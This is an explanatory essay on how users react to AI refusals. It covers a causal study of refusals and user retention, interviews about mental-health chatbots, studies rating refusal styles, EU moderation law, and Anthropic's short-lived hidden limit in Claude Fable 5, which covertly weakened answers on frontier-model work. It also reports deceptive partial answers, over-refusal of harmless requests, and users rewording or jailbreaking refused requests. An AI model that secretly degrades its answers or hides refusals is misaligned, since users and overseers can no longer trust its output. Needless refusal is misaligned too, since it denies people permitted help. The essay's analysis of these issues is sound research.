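It is hard to measure whether refusals drive people away, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner anyway. In a simple comparison, users of a model called Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer. The gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, accounted for differences between the requests.

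Kireyev, a researcher at the London School of Economics, used the randomness in models' answers to make this adjustment. A company could run an experiment by refusing some requests at random, but it would then have to answer some risky requests it would normally refuse. Models already refuse a request on one occasion and answer it on another, which creates a natural experiment where chance, rather than a researcher, sorts people into groups. For example, a request for the plot of a cartoon episode about hypnosis appeared word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4-Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once.

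If chance decided which users got a refusal, the refusal probably caused any consistent difference in what users did next. Identical requests are fairly rare, so Kireyev also compared requests with similar meanings and similar scores from OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates how risky a text is.

The main estimate used every conversation in the sample. For each refused conversation, it compares whether the user wrote again with whether they would have done so after an answer. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so a statistical model predicts it from similar requests that were answered. For one refusal of the cartoon request, the model predicted a 29 per cent chance that the user would have written again after an answer. The user left, which counts as a shortfall of 29 points. Kireyev averaged these differences across the refused conversations and corrected for errors in the predictions.

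The conversations came from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people tried out various models in 2023, and WildChat comes from a free service that offered OpenAI's models. WildChat supplied one sample of general traffic and another of only requests with some sign of risk. Kireyev analysed only the requests in each sample whose risk score was above a low threshold. The study covered 15 models in 19 combinations of model and sample, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate.

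The baseline in the table is the approximate share of refused users who would have written again if the model had answered. It is calculated from figures Kireyev published as a check on labelling errors.

| Model and sample | Baseline | Effect of refusal, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | 34% | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | 27% | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
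| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | 30% | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | 31% | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | 18% | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | 30% | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | 10% | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, risky) | 15% | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | 11% | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
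| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, general) | 3% | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (WildChat, risky) | 2% | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat training (LMSYS) | 7% | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (WildChat, risky) | 24% | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the first seven rows, refusals clearly made users less likely to write again, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, a refusal roughly halved the chance, from 27 to 14 per cent. The other six rows show no clear effect, but some of them are only weak evidence that refusals don't deter users. For example, only about 2 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini users would have written again after an answer, so a refusal could hardly have lowered that figure.

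### The users who try again

Only GPT-3.5-turbo has a sizeable positive estimate, and it is one of the six unclear results because its confidence interval includes zero. Kireyev attributes the estimate to unusually persistent users, who retried or escalated the same request 78 per cent of the time when they wrote something after a refusal. In a separate analysis of closely matched pairs of requests, the estimate was 7.0 points, but it fell to 1.9, which is indistinguishable from zero, when Kireyev paired only requests from different users.

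An AI model also sorted the follow-up messages in all 13 combinations. Of the non-empty messages, 58 per cent repeated or rephrased the refused request, about 20 per cent tried jailbreaks or other kinds of escalation, 10 per cent changed the subject and 8 per cent complained. A user who writes again may therefore be trying to get round the refusal, so Kireyev thinks the estimates understate the damage to satisfied use.

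These figures also give a rough estimate of how many people reword a refused request, which the theory of gaming leaves open. Across the 13 combinations, users wrote again in 3,046 of about 22,200 refused conversations, or 14 per cent, and roughly 2,070 of those messages retried or escalated the request. Users therefore tried again in writing to get the answer in only about one refused conversation in ten, far fewer than one would expect if everyone kept adjusting a request for as long as the answer was worth the effort.

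But a user who leaves a conversation can start a new one. In the largest sample, 93 per cent of conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. In the three largest WildChat samples, both requests came from the same address in about four in five of the closely matched pairs. One user asked GPT-4-Turbo almost the same question twice in a month, left the conversation in which the model refused, and continued the other. Kireyev's method counts the conversation the user left as disengagement, though the user had clearly not given up on the assistant or even on the question.

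The two results for GPT-4o are the closest evidence on why people react differently to the same rule. Refusals by the same version of the model reduced replies by 7.6 points among WildChat's general users and by 2.9 points among those in the risky sample. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who is using the model. The gap is smaller in relative terms, because the general users were also more likely to continue after an answer. A refusal removed about 42 per cent of the expected replies in the general sample and 29 per cent in the risky one. The confidence intervals also overlap, so part of the difference could be chance.

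Most of the 13 models date from 2023 and 2024, and only GPT-4.1-mini, from 2025, is later. The users were trying out free services, and many were enthusiasts or testers. The outcome is whether the user sent another message, and the logs contain no information about users' jobs. The logs therefore cannot show whether people who depend on an assistant persist longer, or whether a refusal led anyone to cancel a subscription.

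The method also assumes that no hidden difference between similar requests affects both the refusal and the user's persistence. Another AI model decided which answers were refusals, and a second one agreed with it 89 per cent of the time. When Kireyev used only the second model's decisions, six of the seven clear effects remained, all except the one for Vicuna-13b.

Models that refuse consistently are the hardest to study this way because they answer few similar requests. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 per cent of the risky requests in its sample, and its estimate was too imprecise to include. A classifier that blocks a whole subject, as Fable 5's did with biology in June, would probably leave even fewer answered requests to compare.

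### After a refusal in a conversation about mental health

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked people what a refusal was like and what they did afterwards. They surveyed 53 people in the United States. Thirty-two had used AI models for mental health support, and 21 were mental health professionals. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals.

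Survey participants also rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals rated them 4.07 on average and users 3.64, both near the midpoint. Participants expected the effects to be somewhat better in the long term than in the short term. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences.

One man interviewed thought of ChatGPT as a friend and became angry and sad when it refused to continue. He later decided that it had been right to tell him to seek help. He thought this advice was easier to accept because he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another user came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but "still felt like nobody could help me".

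A third participant used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide as well as for mental health support. When she asked about a prayer, ChatGPT replied that it could not break curses for her, which she found insulting. She moved to Gemini, Google's assistant. It could not go as deep as she wanted, but she said that "at least it could guide me somehow". This is the clearest case of someone leaving an assistant because of refusals, but it is only one person's account.

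Refusals also changed what some users felt able to say. One man told the assistant that alcohol made him more tired than it had when he was young, and it told him to see a doctor. He began to feel that it was no longer on his side and to wonder what would happen to the information he gave it. A refusal can therefore also make someone worry about exposure for the first time.

These users' dependence on assistants had nothing to do with income. A woman with a disability said that chatbots let her save her energy for the people she could be with, and that without ChatGPT she would be "more alone and more sad". The man near the hospital had another place to go. Tang and colleagues were not testing whether having alternatives explains who accepts a refusal, and six interviews are too few to answer that question. The participants also chose to take part, and some were recalling strong emotions.

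### Would Rahman's predictors sort assistant users?

Neither Kireyev nor Tang and colleagues tested Rahman's three predictors, so applying them to assistants is an inference. Success on the platform carries over least well, because most assistant users have no public score that others use to choose between them. The nearest equivalent is an account's standing, including any verified access, but most users cannot see how a company rates them.

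A past setback probably affects how users respond, and so does its size. An ordinary user whose question is refused once loses only the answer, and might reword the question once before moving on. A suspended account is much more like a fall in a freelancer's score, because the loss continues until the user does something about it.

Dependence seems the most promising of the three. People are less dependent when they can easily do the same thing elsewhere, which assistant users can often do much more easily than freelancers. A freelancer who leaves a platform gives up reviews and clients, while an assistant user may lose saved conversations and familiar habits but can usually paste the same question into a rival assistant a minute later. Users can also keep both assistants. A developer might take only security questions to a second company and do everything else with the first. To the first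 company, the developer would look like a loyal customer who had lost interest in security.

Switching to a rival assistant helps most when one company's filter makes a mistake that the rival's does not. It helps less when several companies restrict the same subject, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do with cybersecurity. A user may also turn to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Someone who runs one privately has no account to lose, and so has less reason to hold back. But open-weight models can refuse too, and refusals by one of them, Vicuna-33b, had one of the larger effects in Kireyev's study. Running a capable model also takes equipment and skill, so this option is more realistic for the developer than for the nurse.

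An employer can remove these choices by approving only one assistant. A developer who works there resembles a freelancer who depends on one platform, even if they could easily switch assistants at home. If refusals might also count against the whole organisation's access, the developer has a strong reason to avoid anything that sounds like an attack. The developer could secretly use a personal account instead. Like the freelancers who took clients off the platform, they would escape one rule by breaking another, and they could face discipline at work.

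Verified access could make people bolder or more cautious. Members know that certain work is allowed, which should make them more willing to ask for it, but they also know the company can withdraw their access. A security researcher with intact access is in much the same position as the freelancer with a score of 92, and might avoid borderline requests even when they are permitted. If the researcher loses that access, they no longer have it to protect by being cautious, and reapplying or trying another company becomes more attractive.

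| Assistant user | Dependence and alternatives | Setback | Predicted response (all inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse with an occasional question | Low; can ask a colleague or another assistant | One refusal | Rewords once or goes elsewhere |
| Developer who chooses their own tools | Moderate; rivals and open-weight models available | Repeated refusals on one subject | Moves that subject to another model and keeps the rest |
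| Developer with one assistant approved by an employer | High at work | None yet, but colleagues have heard of restrictions | Avoids borderline requests or secretly uses another tool |
| Security researcher with verified access | High; a rival may require a new application | None | Stays well inside the permitted work |
| Security researcher who has lost that access | High | Loss of access | Reapplies, experiments or changes company |

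The nurse's row is the least certain. A casual user has good reason to experiment because retrying is easy, but Rahman's finding that people who don't depend on a platform look elsewhere suggests that the user would leave. Either option may take less than a minute, and the choice could depend on which browser tab is already open. In Kireyev's logs, most users who were refused did not write again in the same conversation, but the logs don't show whether they opened another one, asked a different assistant or stopped looking.

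Researchers could test the predictions by combining the two approaches. They would recruit people who use assistants for different purposes, ask how much of their work depends on each assistant, and record their conversations with permission. They would then use Kireyev's method to identify refusals that were largely due to chance, and compare people who had received one with similar people who had not. They would need to follow everyone for several weeks, across every assistant they used, to distinguish people who had switched to a rival from those who had become afraid to ask.

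## What explanations and disclosure change

Knowing why a platform removed a post can help a user correct the next one instead of changing the wrong thing. Reddit is a good place to test this because its volunteer moderators explain only some removals. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analyzed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. They linked the explanations users received to how often those users posted afterwards and how often moderators removed the later posts.

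Users who had received explanations had lower odds of having a post removed later. Many explanations taught people how a community worked, for instance by naming the rule a post had broken. Explanations from bots did about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for large companies because their staff could not explain every automated decision.

The study does not prove that explanations caused the improvement, because moderators chose which removals to explain. They may have been more likely to explain removals to people who had made an honest mistake and would have done better next time anyway. The researchers could see only explanations posted in public, so some users they counted as having no explanation had probably received one privately, which would make explanations look less useful than they are. People who stop posting also have no more posts to remove, so researchers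 can mistake quitting for learning unless they account for it.

Reddit communities usually publish their rules, so a moderator who removes a post and writes "no memes on weekdays" is citing a rule that anyone can read and follow. An Airbnb host whose listing drops in the search results has no published rules like these to consult. The Reddit finding is therefore stronger evidence for explanations that tell people what to do next time than for vaguer ones.

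### How people rate refusals

Research on AI refusals has mostly measured whether people like them. In 2024 Wester and colleagues found that brief refusals frustrated people more than those that added information or pointed to something else. Later studies have compared possible additions more closely.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot replies each, 3,840 in all. Each request sounded harmless, but participants were also told to imagine a motive behind it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might want them for a coffee-table book or want to turn them into something offensive. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, and they were of five kinds: a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered related information, and a partial answer that stayed general and did not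 mention that anything was missing.

Participants preferred full answers whatever motive they imagined, and partial answers came second. Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again more than twice as much as a partial answer did. Refusals that gave a reason rated between partial answers and flat refusals, slightly ahead of refusals that offered related information.

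The transparency result is odd because participants rated the model as more open about its decision when it concealed its refusal behind a partial answer than when it stated the refusal. Zheng and colleagues describe the partial answer as creating "an illusion of compliance", which makes it similar to a silent limit.

Participants rated each reply immediately and never had to rely on it. Someone who later discovered the omission might think much less of the assistant. Participants were also role-playing a single exchange, so the study cannot show how people react when they need an answer and can ask a follow-up question. The nine models the researchers tested seldom gave partial answers of this kind, and reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked such answers last. If companies trained assistants to maximise ratings like these participants', users would probably get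 fewer plain refusals and more hidden ones.

People also dislike refusals when the questions are their own. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, a user puts a question to two models and votes for the better response or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest with about 88 per cent accuracy. The labels distinguished ethical refusals, which cited concerns such as safety or the law, from technical refusals, which cited a lack of ability or information.

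| Type of response | Share of all responses | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4 per cent of the time against an ordinary answer, and technical refusals won 13 per cent. The difference remained when Pasch adjusted for the models and the length of the responses. He suggests that people accept a technical refusal as a limitation of the system but feel judged by an ethical one. The votes cannot confirm this, since nobody recorded why people voted as they did.

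Longer ethical refusals won more often. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Pasch takes this as a sign that users appreciate reasons and alternatives, but the same increase was associated with a 7.9-point gain across all types of response, so voters may simply prefer longer replies. Refusals that stuck more closely to the subject of the request also won more often, though by only 1.6 points.

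Voters were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when a request was obviously risky. Ethical refusals won 11 per cent of votes if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the request and 7 per cent if it had not. The tool had not flagged 70 per cent of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. Some of these unflagged requests concerned light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games, and answering them would be better than explaining the refusal more clearly.

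Chatbot Arena probably makes refusals look worse than they would in ordinary use, because its voters usually see another model's answer beside the refusal. A nurse using only one assistant doesn't see that an answer was available.

### When refusals become frequent

An explanation may also become less effective if people see it often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people in the United States read responses to 18 general questions on subjects such as health and law. Some answers were true and some were false. One group saw no refusals, while the others saw two or four, with or without an explanation. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

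| Refusals among the 18 responses | Satisfaction with refusals, no explanation | Satisfaction with refusals, explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement was clear when refusals were rare. With four refusals, it was small enough to be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot make up for refusing too often. But the study used only two explanations, so people with two refusals saw each explanation once, and people with four saw each twice. Those with four may have tired of the repeated wording more than of the refusals.

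Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even when the refusals were explained, although they could tell to some extent that the false answers were less accurate. The refusals also didn't lead them to trust the remaining answers more, which might have happened if they had taken a refusal as a sign of care. But the refusals did little damage to the system's overall ratings, which were similar in all five groups, except that people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that never refused.

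The assistant attributed these refusals to too little information or conflicting information, not to a policy. That implies it would have answered if it could, whereas a policy refusal implies that it could answer but won't. Since the Arena voters were harsher on ethical refusals than on technical ones, an explanation that cites a policy might help less than these did, even when refusals are rare. The result is also hard to apply to a developer whose work has just stopped, because the participants had not chosen the questions and had no stake in the answers.

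### Liking an explanation and learning from it

None of these three studies tested whether people learned what the assistant would refuse next time. The Reddit study came closer, because it followed what users did later. People can easily be satisfied with a reply that teaches them little. The developer who wanted a demonstration exploit may be pleased by a warm, vague reply, but a curt "I can help repair this flaw but not attack it" would be more useful for planning the next request.

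Assistants often give reasons that are poorly suited to teaching a rule. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,200 responses from 16 recent models to 200 harmful requests. Most of the models justified their refusals mainly by describing what was ethically wrong with the request, rather than by citing the company's rules. In 2 per cent of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and returned only an error.

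An ethical reason may suit someone who asked for help with a crime, but it is little use to the nurse, who already knows that poisoning people is wrong and is trying to treat someone. If the assistant said that the company restricts information about lethal doses, the nurse would learn roughly what was restricted and that the company had restricted it. Li and colleagues used only harmful requests, so models may word their refusals differently when they mistakenly refuse a harmless one.

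An explanation also has to be true. Users would have learned the wrong rule from GPT-4.1's criticisms of the length of texts, however reasonable they sounded.

Researchers could test directly what people learn from explanations by showing them several refusals, with different kinds of explanation, and asking them to predict which of a new set of requests the assistant would answer. Participants could also rewrite a refused request and try again. The researchers would need to count how many permitted requests succeeded after rewriting and how many forbidden ones got through, because an explanation can help people do either.

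Suppose an assistant refuses 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and a clear explanation lets half of each group succeed on the second attempt. The explanation would help 450 people with harmless requests but also let through 50 harmful ones. It is clearly worth giving for a filter on swearing, but a company might reasonably decide to explain much less about a filter on biological weapons.

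### Fable 5's silent limit

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it went further than withholding an explanation by not telling users when one of the model's limits took effect. The limit applied to work towards building the most advanced language models, including requests about the first stage of training, the systems that spread training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic did tell users when the model's separate filters for biology and cybersecurity took effect.

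Anthropic did disclose that the limit existed, on page 13 of a 319-page system card, its safety report on the model. Nathan Lambert, who researches and builds open models, reproduced the original passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fable would still reply, with no switch to another model and no notice. Anthropic would make the reply less effective by methods such as these:

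- changing the user's prompt
- steering vectors, which alter the model's internal activity as it works
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters.

A developer who received a poor answer could not tell whether the problem was hard or Anthropic had weakened the answer. The weakening could be considerable. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, though Anthropic launched a later version.

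The company expected the limit to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to the original wording quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). The limit could matter much more to a laboratory that builds models than this average suggests. If the affected organisations sent 0.1 per cent of all requests, as many as 30 per cent of their requests could have received a weakened answer.

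Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. A technical limit would also stop people willing to break them.

Objections began within hours. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without its user's knowledge "categorically misaligned", and wrote that he could not trust Fable in his own field. He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier that openly switched these requests to a weaker model. Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else,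 which would increase the imbalance of power. Understanding AI reported that other critics worried that a hidden limit could distort the results of academics who needed to measure the model's abilities.

Some of these objections, such as Howard's about who gets to use the best model, would apply equally to a visible restriction. Lambert's question about the classifier concerns only the secrecy. Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept restricting requests about building frontier models. On 10 June, a day after the launch, it announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and it revised the system card the next day. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

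### Why hide a limit?

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes a statement in which Anthropic explained why it originally hid the safeguard from users. A rival who wants help with a training system can probe a visible safeguard by sending many versions of a request, seeing which ones trigger the notice, and settling on wording that avoids it. To withstand this, the filter has to cover a wider range of requests, so it takes longer to get right and catches more harmless ones. Without a notice, probing is much harder and the filter can be narrow. Anthropic said this allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

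In effect, Anthropic was betting that opacity would do more good than harm. The reasoning is sound but limited. After the reversal, the company warned that users might see more false positives, but it did not say how many more.

Mowshowitz accepts that hiding the limit kept it narrow but still thinks hiding it was a serious mistake, because of the effect on everyone else. Suppose the hidden limit weakens 30 answers in every 100,000, while a visible one would have to cover ten times as many and would send 300 to Opus. If users suspect hidden weakening in 3 per cent of cases, the hidden limit leaves them with 3,000 answers they cannot rely on. Nearly all of those suspicions would be wrong, but users could not tell which.

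The 3 per cent figure is Mowshowitz's illustration, and nobody has measured how far suspicion spread. The argument would hold with a much lower figure. If a suspicious answer is as bad as a visible fallback, and there are 300 visible fallbacks per 100,000 requests, hidden weakening would cause more trouble once suspicion affected more than about 0.3 per cent of requests. A suspicious answer may be less bad than a fallback for a casual question, and worse for a researcher who has to repeat an experiment.

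A hidden limit also makes mistakes harder to find. Someone whose harmless request triggered it would not know to complain, so outsiders could not check the claim that it produced very few false positives. People notice visible errors, and Fable was already answering "What is protein?" normally when Understanding AI published its article about the fallback on that question, in the week of the launch. Anthropic's August update to the biology filter shows that a company can narrow a visible filter too, given time, so the main benefit of secrecy for Anthropic was avoiding a delay.

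The company had other ways to restrict this work. Mowshowitz suggests removing people from Fable, banning accounts or admitting only approved users. Foreign laboratories can respond to a ban by opening new accounts, and Anthropic later said that foreign adversaries had been its main target. Approving users in advance would be more effective against them, but it would also keep out independent researchers until someone had checked them.

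He also points out that every AI company's training discourages some kinds of answer in ways users cannot see. Companies can't disclose all of these, because they don't always know what their training has inhibited. But Anthropic could have told the user about the silent limit, because its system had identified a particular request and, by design, made the answer worse.

### Hidden demotion of posts

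Social media companies have also announced general policies without telling users when they apply them. Facebook announced that it would demote "borderline" posts, much as Anthropic's system card disclosed the limit on Fable, but users could not tell from either announcement whether the policy had affected them.

Platforms and AI companies have similar reasons for secrecy. A spammer who learns that a platform has hidden their account can open another the same day, but one who doesn't know may keep posting to nobody. The case for secrecy is much weaker with an ordinary creator who has misunderstood a rule and would gladly follow it. Platforms often can't tell the two apart, and AI companies have the same problem with requests about training a model.

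Influencers, however, can see that their views have fallen, although disputes over shadowbanning show how hard it is to interpret a fall. A developer who receives a weakened answer has no such number. The developer could ask another model the same question and compare the answers, which is quicker than anything an influencer can do, but would have to suspect a problem first.

The harm can also spread further than it does on platforms, where demotion reduces a post's audience but leaves the post intact. If an assistant deliberately gives second-rate advice about a training system, a developer may build on it and discover the problem weeks later. If the assistant had openly refused, the developer would have looked for help elsewhere immediately.

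### What EU law requires of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act limits this kind of secrecy. Article 17 requires hosting services to give users specific reasons when they restrict content they consider illegal or against their terms, whether by removing it, demoting it, cutting off its advertising income or suspending the user's account. The company has to state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision. These requirements have applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to other hosting services since February 2024. Larger platforms must also handle complaints, and may not resolve them solely by automated means.

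An Amsterdam court applied these rules to shadowbanning in July 2024. X had restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account after he posted about a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material. The court found that X had failed to give him the statement of reasons that Article 17 required.

The Act still allows some secrecy. Platforms don't have to explain restrictions on deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, an exception consistent with the usual argument about spammers. For other content, they have to explain only restrictions based on illegality or the platform's terms. If a video reaches few people because the recommendation system predicts that they won't watch it, YouTube doesn't have to give the creator an individual explanation, although the Act requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommendation systems. It is less clear whether platforms must explain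 demoting "borderline" posts, because a company may demote them while maintaining that they break no rule.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through an app. A labour platform must tell them what kinds of decisions its automated systems make or support, the main parameters those systems use, and the relative importance of each. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, such as one about work assignments or pay. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for completed work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then ask for a human to review the decision, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account.

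Most of these rights cover self-employed workers as well as employees. An Uber driver in an EU country could use them to ask whether declining requests had affected later offers, the question the driver at the UK workshop could not answer. That driver would not benefit, since the UK has left the EU. Most Airbnb hosts would not benefit either, because the directive excludes services whose main purpose is to share or make money from assets such as flats. YouTube creators probably fall outside it too, since they don't normally make videos at the request of a customer YouTube has found for them.

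Many workers the directive covers will also have to wait, because all but four EU countries missed the December deadline for putting it into national law, as Stawiska reported. The Digital Services Act is a regulation and binds companies directly, but a directive generally cannot impose duties on a private company until a country has passed its own law. In the other 23 countries, courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the European Commission can take governments to court for being late. Neither gives a driver there a straightforward right to demand an explanation from Uber now.

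### Whether the laws reach a chatbot's refusal

The Platform Work Directive does not apply when an assistant refuses an ordinary user. Anthropic does not organise the nurse's work for a customer, nor that of a freelancer who uses Claude for a job found on Upwork. The directive could apply if a labour platform used a chatbot to assign jobs or decide whose account to suspend, and the duties would then fall on the labour platform.

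Article 17 of the Digital Services Act does not fit a refusal well either. It protects users of hosting services, which store information that users provide, when the service restricts their information or their access. When Claude declines to answer the nurse, Anthropic withholds text that its own model would have written, and removes nothing the nurse posted. Fable's original silent limit would probably have escaped Article 17 for the same reason, even though demoting a user's post with the same secrecy could break the law. Treating a chatbot with web search as a search engine would not bring refusals under Article 17, since search engines have separate duties under the Act.

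The argument is stronger when a company suspends an account. Assistants commonly store users' conversations and files, and Article 17 covers the suspension of a service "in whole or in part" when the reason is information the user provided. If an AI company closed an account over prohibited prompts, the user could argue that the company was acting as a host and owed them a statement of reasons. The company could answer that storage is only incidental to generating text. That answer would be harder to defend for content that users publish through the service, such as a custom chatbot in a public gallery, because this is much closer to ordinary hosting.

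Companies could follow the same standard voluntarily. A visible fallback already meets part of it.

| What Article 17 requires for a restricted post | What a user learned from Fable 5's visible fallback |
|---|---|
| The kind of restriction | A notice of the switch, and the name of the model that answered |
| The facts behind the decision | Usually not which words or message caused it |
| The rule applied | At most a broad category, such as "cyber", for developers using the API |
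| Whether automated tools were involved | Yes, since Anthropic describes its classifiers publicly |
| How to challenge the decision | A button for reporting mistakes, with no individual ruling |

Giving the missing facts for every refusal would also help attackers, so account suspensions are a better place to start. Users have much more to lose from a suspension than from a refusal, and suspensions are far rarer, so staff could write and review the reasons. A company could tell a suspended developer which project caused concern, which rule it appeared to break and what evidence would restore access, without revealing the exact trigger.
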